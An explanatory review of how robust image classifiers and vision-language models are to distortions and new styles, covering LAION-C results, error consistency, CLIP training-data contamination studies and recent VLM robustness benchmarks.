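| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
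| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |

The best person beat the best model on mosaics and did about as well on glitched pictures and vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model led by 18 to 41 points. EVA-G, a large network, had the highest overall score at 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. In 2018, networks did worse than people on nearly every distortion. The ResNet-50 in this test, trained only on ImageNet, still did much worse than people, scoring 19.9%.

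"Best person" is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people were tested on each one. The overall figure of 55.2% combines the best scores of different people.

The models' lead on covered objects may also come mostly from using the background rather than recognising the objects. Li and colleagues think that models use background clues, such as a strip of water still visible when stickers hide nearly all of a boat. A model that relies on the water would label that image correctly but fail if the boat were in a garage.

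Training methods may also matter. The EVA networks learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which Li and colleagues suggest could help them recognize covered objects. If so, their training included something similar to stickers and shapes even if the web pictures did not. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, another network trained to fill in hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

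### Different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their successes and failures coincide:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% of pictures by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38.

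On LAION-C, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45, within the range that earlier work had found for older models. The newer models were more accurate, but their mistakes were not much more like people's. However, only one person viewed each image, so it is unknown how well people agree with one another on these images.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using an older set of distorted pictures and four people for each type and strength of distortion. People agreed with each other more than with any model. Models trained on both images and text came closest most consistently.

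### What training on the distortions adds

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to answer. To check this, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large network trained on about 2 billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
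| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

Most of the pictures therefore contain enough information to be solved, even with the strongest version of vertical lines, where accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell by only 0.6 points.

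ViT-H scored well above chance before this training, so it was already considerably robust to distortions that were probably rare in its data. But training on them raised its scores by about 30 points on average, so web-scale data had not removed the gap between distortions a network has trained on and those it hasn't.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merely seeing a distortion in web data. The network was trained on hundreds of thousands of distorted pictures, correctly labelled with the same 16 categories as the test. A few mosaics among billions of web images would provide much weaker training. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relies on clues that people don't use, and they advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

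### More images do not guarantee robustness

Two mid-sized networks tested in LAION-C have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (85.4% and 85.5%), but the one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. The LAION network uses larger image patches, which may explain some of the difference, but training on more web images was clearly not enough to put it ahead.

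Familiar corruptions can be difficult too. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C averages 25.7%, with 55.0% for changes in brightness but only 13.0% for Gaussian noise. The web contains noisy pictures, but CLIP evidently hadn't learned from them to handle this much noise.

Data quality may matter more than quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares CLIP models trained on different datasets. On ImageNet-C at medium strength, the failure rate was 25.8% for a model trained on 400 million pairs, 22.0% for one trained on a far larger dataset, and 19.3% for one trained on more carefully filtered data.

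### Removing the most similar training images

A more direct test of whether a model depends on familiar examples is to remove them from the training data and retrain it. Three studies did this with CLIP, using artistic styles instead of distortions. Researchers dispute why CLIP does well on drawings while ImageNet-trained networks do poorly.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION for images that closely matched the test images. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those without similar images there.

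They then removed the images that gave LAION its advantage. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, measured with CLIP's own features. They deleted x from LAION if, for some test image t,

s(t, x) > max over z in ImageNet of s(t, z)

The researchers removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. They also added ImageNet's training images to the LAION set, so that the two collections were equally close to the test images.

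CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would probably score about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of its performance and that the scale and variety of its data help it learn more general features.

They acknowledged that the deletion had a limit. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals and objects remained.

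### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) called this leftover problem domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain other images of the same kind as the test images, such as sketches of different objects. It differs from sample contamination, in which a test image or a near copy is in the training data. The paper found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned collection were still "renditions", a category that includes sketches, paintings and clip art, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

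To remove renditions altogether, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. The main criterion was whether the image kept the fine texture of a photograph. They kept only images classified with high confidence, which gave 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image.

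| Training data (57 million images each) | Photographs correct | Renditions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on them by more than half, but hardly changed its accuracy on photographs. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on random LAION images, with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Adding more photographs didn't close the gap within this range.

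CLIP did learn something about renditions from photographs, since it needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings when training included more photographs. The filter's target precision was 98%, so around a million of the 57 million images may not have been pure photographs, and the 17.8% may slightly overstate what CLIP can learn from photographs alone.

### New combinations of object and style

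Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, built training sets that controlled which objects appeared in which styles. They added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" scribbles to a collection of mostly photographs. They always tested on the same classes in one style, such as sketches, and left those combinations out of training.

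CLIP recognised 19.5% of the test sketches when trained on photographs alone. Adding every style except sketches to the training data raised this to 30.1%, so variety helped even without the test style. When the training data also included sketches of the tested classes, accuracy was 44.3%.

Adding sketches of some classes did not always help with others. When the training sketches showed objects that were also possible answers in the test, accuracy on the remaining classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut, which was to label any sketch as one of the objects sketched in training. They replaced these sketches with ones of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

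CLIP failed more completely on Quickdraw scribbles, recognising 50.7% of those from classes it had seen scribbled but only 1.7% from other classes. Inside the network, scribbles shared fewer features and fewer important neurons with other styles. CLIP seems to have learned to recognise scribbles separately, without connecting them to photographs of the same objects.

### Whether the three studies conflict

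The studies' results are more consistent with each other than their conclusions are. The table shows how much of CLIP's accuracy remained after each kind of removal. The figures are for sketches in the 2023 and 2025 studies and are averaged over several kinds of rendition in the 2024 study.

| Study | Missing from training | Accuracy | Accuracy with those images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
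| Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) | Images closest to the test sketches | 44.8% | 50.2% | 89% |
| Kempf and colleagues | Sketches of all possible answers | 36.9% | 44.3% | 83% |
| Kempf and colleagues | All sketches, but not other styles | 30.1% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Kempf and colleagues | All styles except photographs | 19.5% | 44.3% | 44% |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) | Nearly all renditions | 17.8% | 39.6% | 45% |

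CLIP lost more accuracy as the removal became broader. In the two experiments that left mostly photographs, the models kept almost the same share of their accuracy, although the networks were different and the amounts of data were very different. The match may be partly a coincidence, but the two results show no sign of contradicting each other.

The disagreement is about what the 2023 result means. The 2024 paper presents its findings as a direct challenge to the earlier paper. They undermine the idea that scale and variety alone made CLIP robust to new styles, but not the narrower finding that CLIP doesn't need near copies of the test images. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the two results could be reconciled if CLIP combines what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from drawings of other things, though they add that further analysis would have to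 rule out other causes.

The broad removal is the closer parallel to unforeseen perturbations, since the designer has no examples of them on any object. But a drawing differs from a photograph in more ways than a blurred photograph does, so CLIP might generalise better to new distortions than to new styles. A direct test would be to remove all blurred pictures from LAION and retrain CLIP, which none of the three studies did.

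### Contamination without access to the training data

Retraining CLIP from scratch takes several days on multiple powerful processors, even at the reduced scale of these studies. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses less compute by training an existing CLIP model to forget particular visual domains while it keeps learning from general images. Tests on the forgotten domains exposed weaknesses in methods that rely on what CLIP had learned beforehand. Forgetting only approximates retraining without those domains, because the model may keep traces of them or lose other useful features.

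*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that many developers disclose little about their data or augmentation, so outsiders can't check what many models were trained on. Test data collected after a model's release prevents sample contamination but not domain contamination. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found this in forecasting, where the benefit of familiar training data persisted on later test data.

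### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were old models by December 2026. A search of preprints that month found no LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026, although *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's distortions to test a method that adapts models during use. Tests with other distortions give some idea of how newer models perform, but they don't check whether those distortions were absent from the training data.

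*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to pictures in multiple-choice questions. Its main comparison covered nine open-weight models that take images and text. On the more visual of two question sets, most mild distortions lowered scores by a point or less. However, mild glass blur, also an ImageNet-C corruption, lowered them by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded distortions did at full strength.

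Resampling and geometric distortions caused the largest losses. In the worst case, Molmo2-8B's accuracy fell by 33.9 points, from 88.4% to 54.5%. The model could answer about 40% of the questions correctly without any picture, so this distortion removed about 70% of the accuracy it gained from the pictures. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Two commercial models also handled noise much better than rotation. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 91.6% on a test with 250 scientific figures, 91.3% when the figures were noisy and 70.2% when they were rotated. Gemini scored 90.2% on both the original and noisy figures, and 72.0% on the rotated ones.

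*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that combine several kinds of input under strong distortions. Noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11.3 points for the eight open ones. The proprietary models were more accurate overall but no more robust to noise.

Researchers disagree about where the weakness lies. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) also found that such models often fail to match rotated versions of the same image, especially with symbols. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part that processes images seemed to retain the information needed for the match, but the language part's answers did not reflect it. By contrast, *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) attributes robustness gaps to enlarging the language part without comparable improvements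 to the image part. If the first account is right for a given model, training on more varied images may not help much unless it also teaches the language part to use the information the image part retains.
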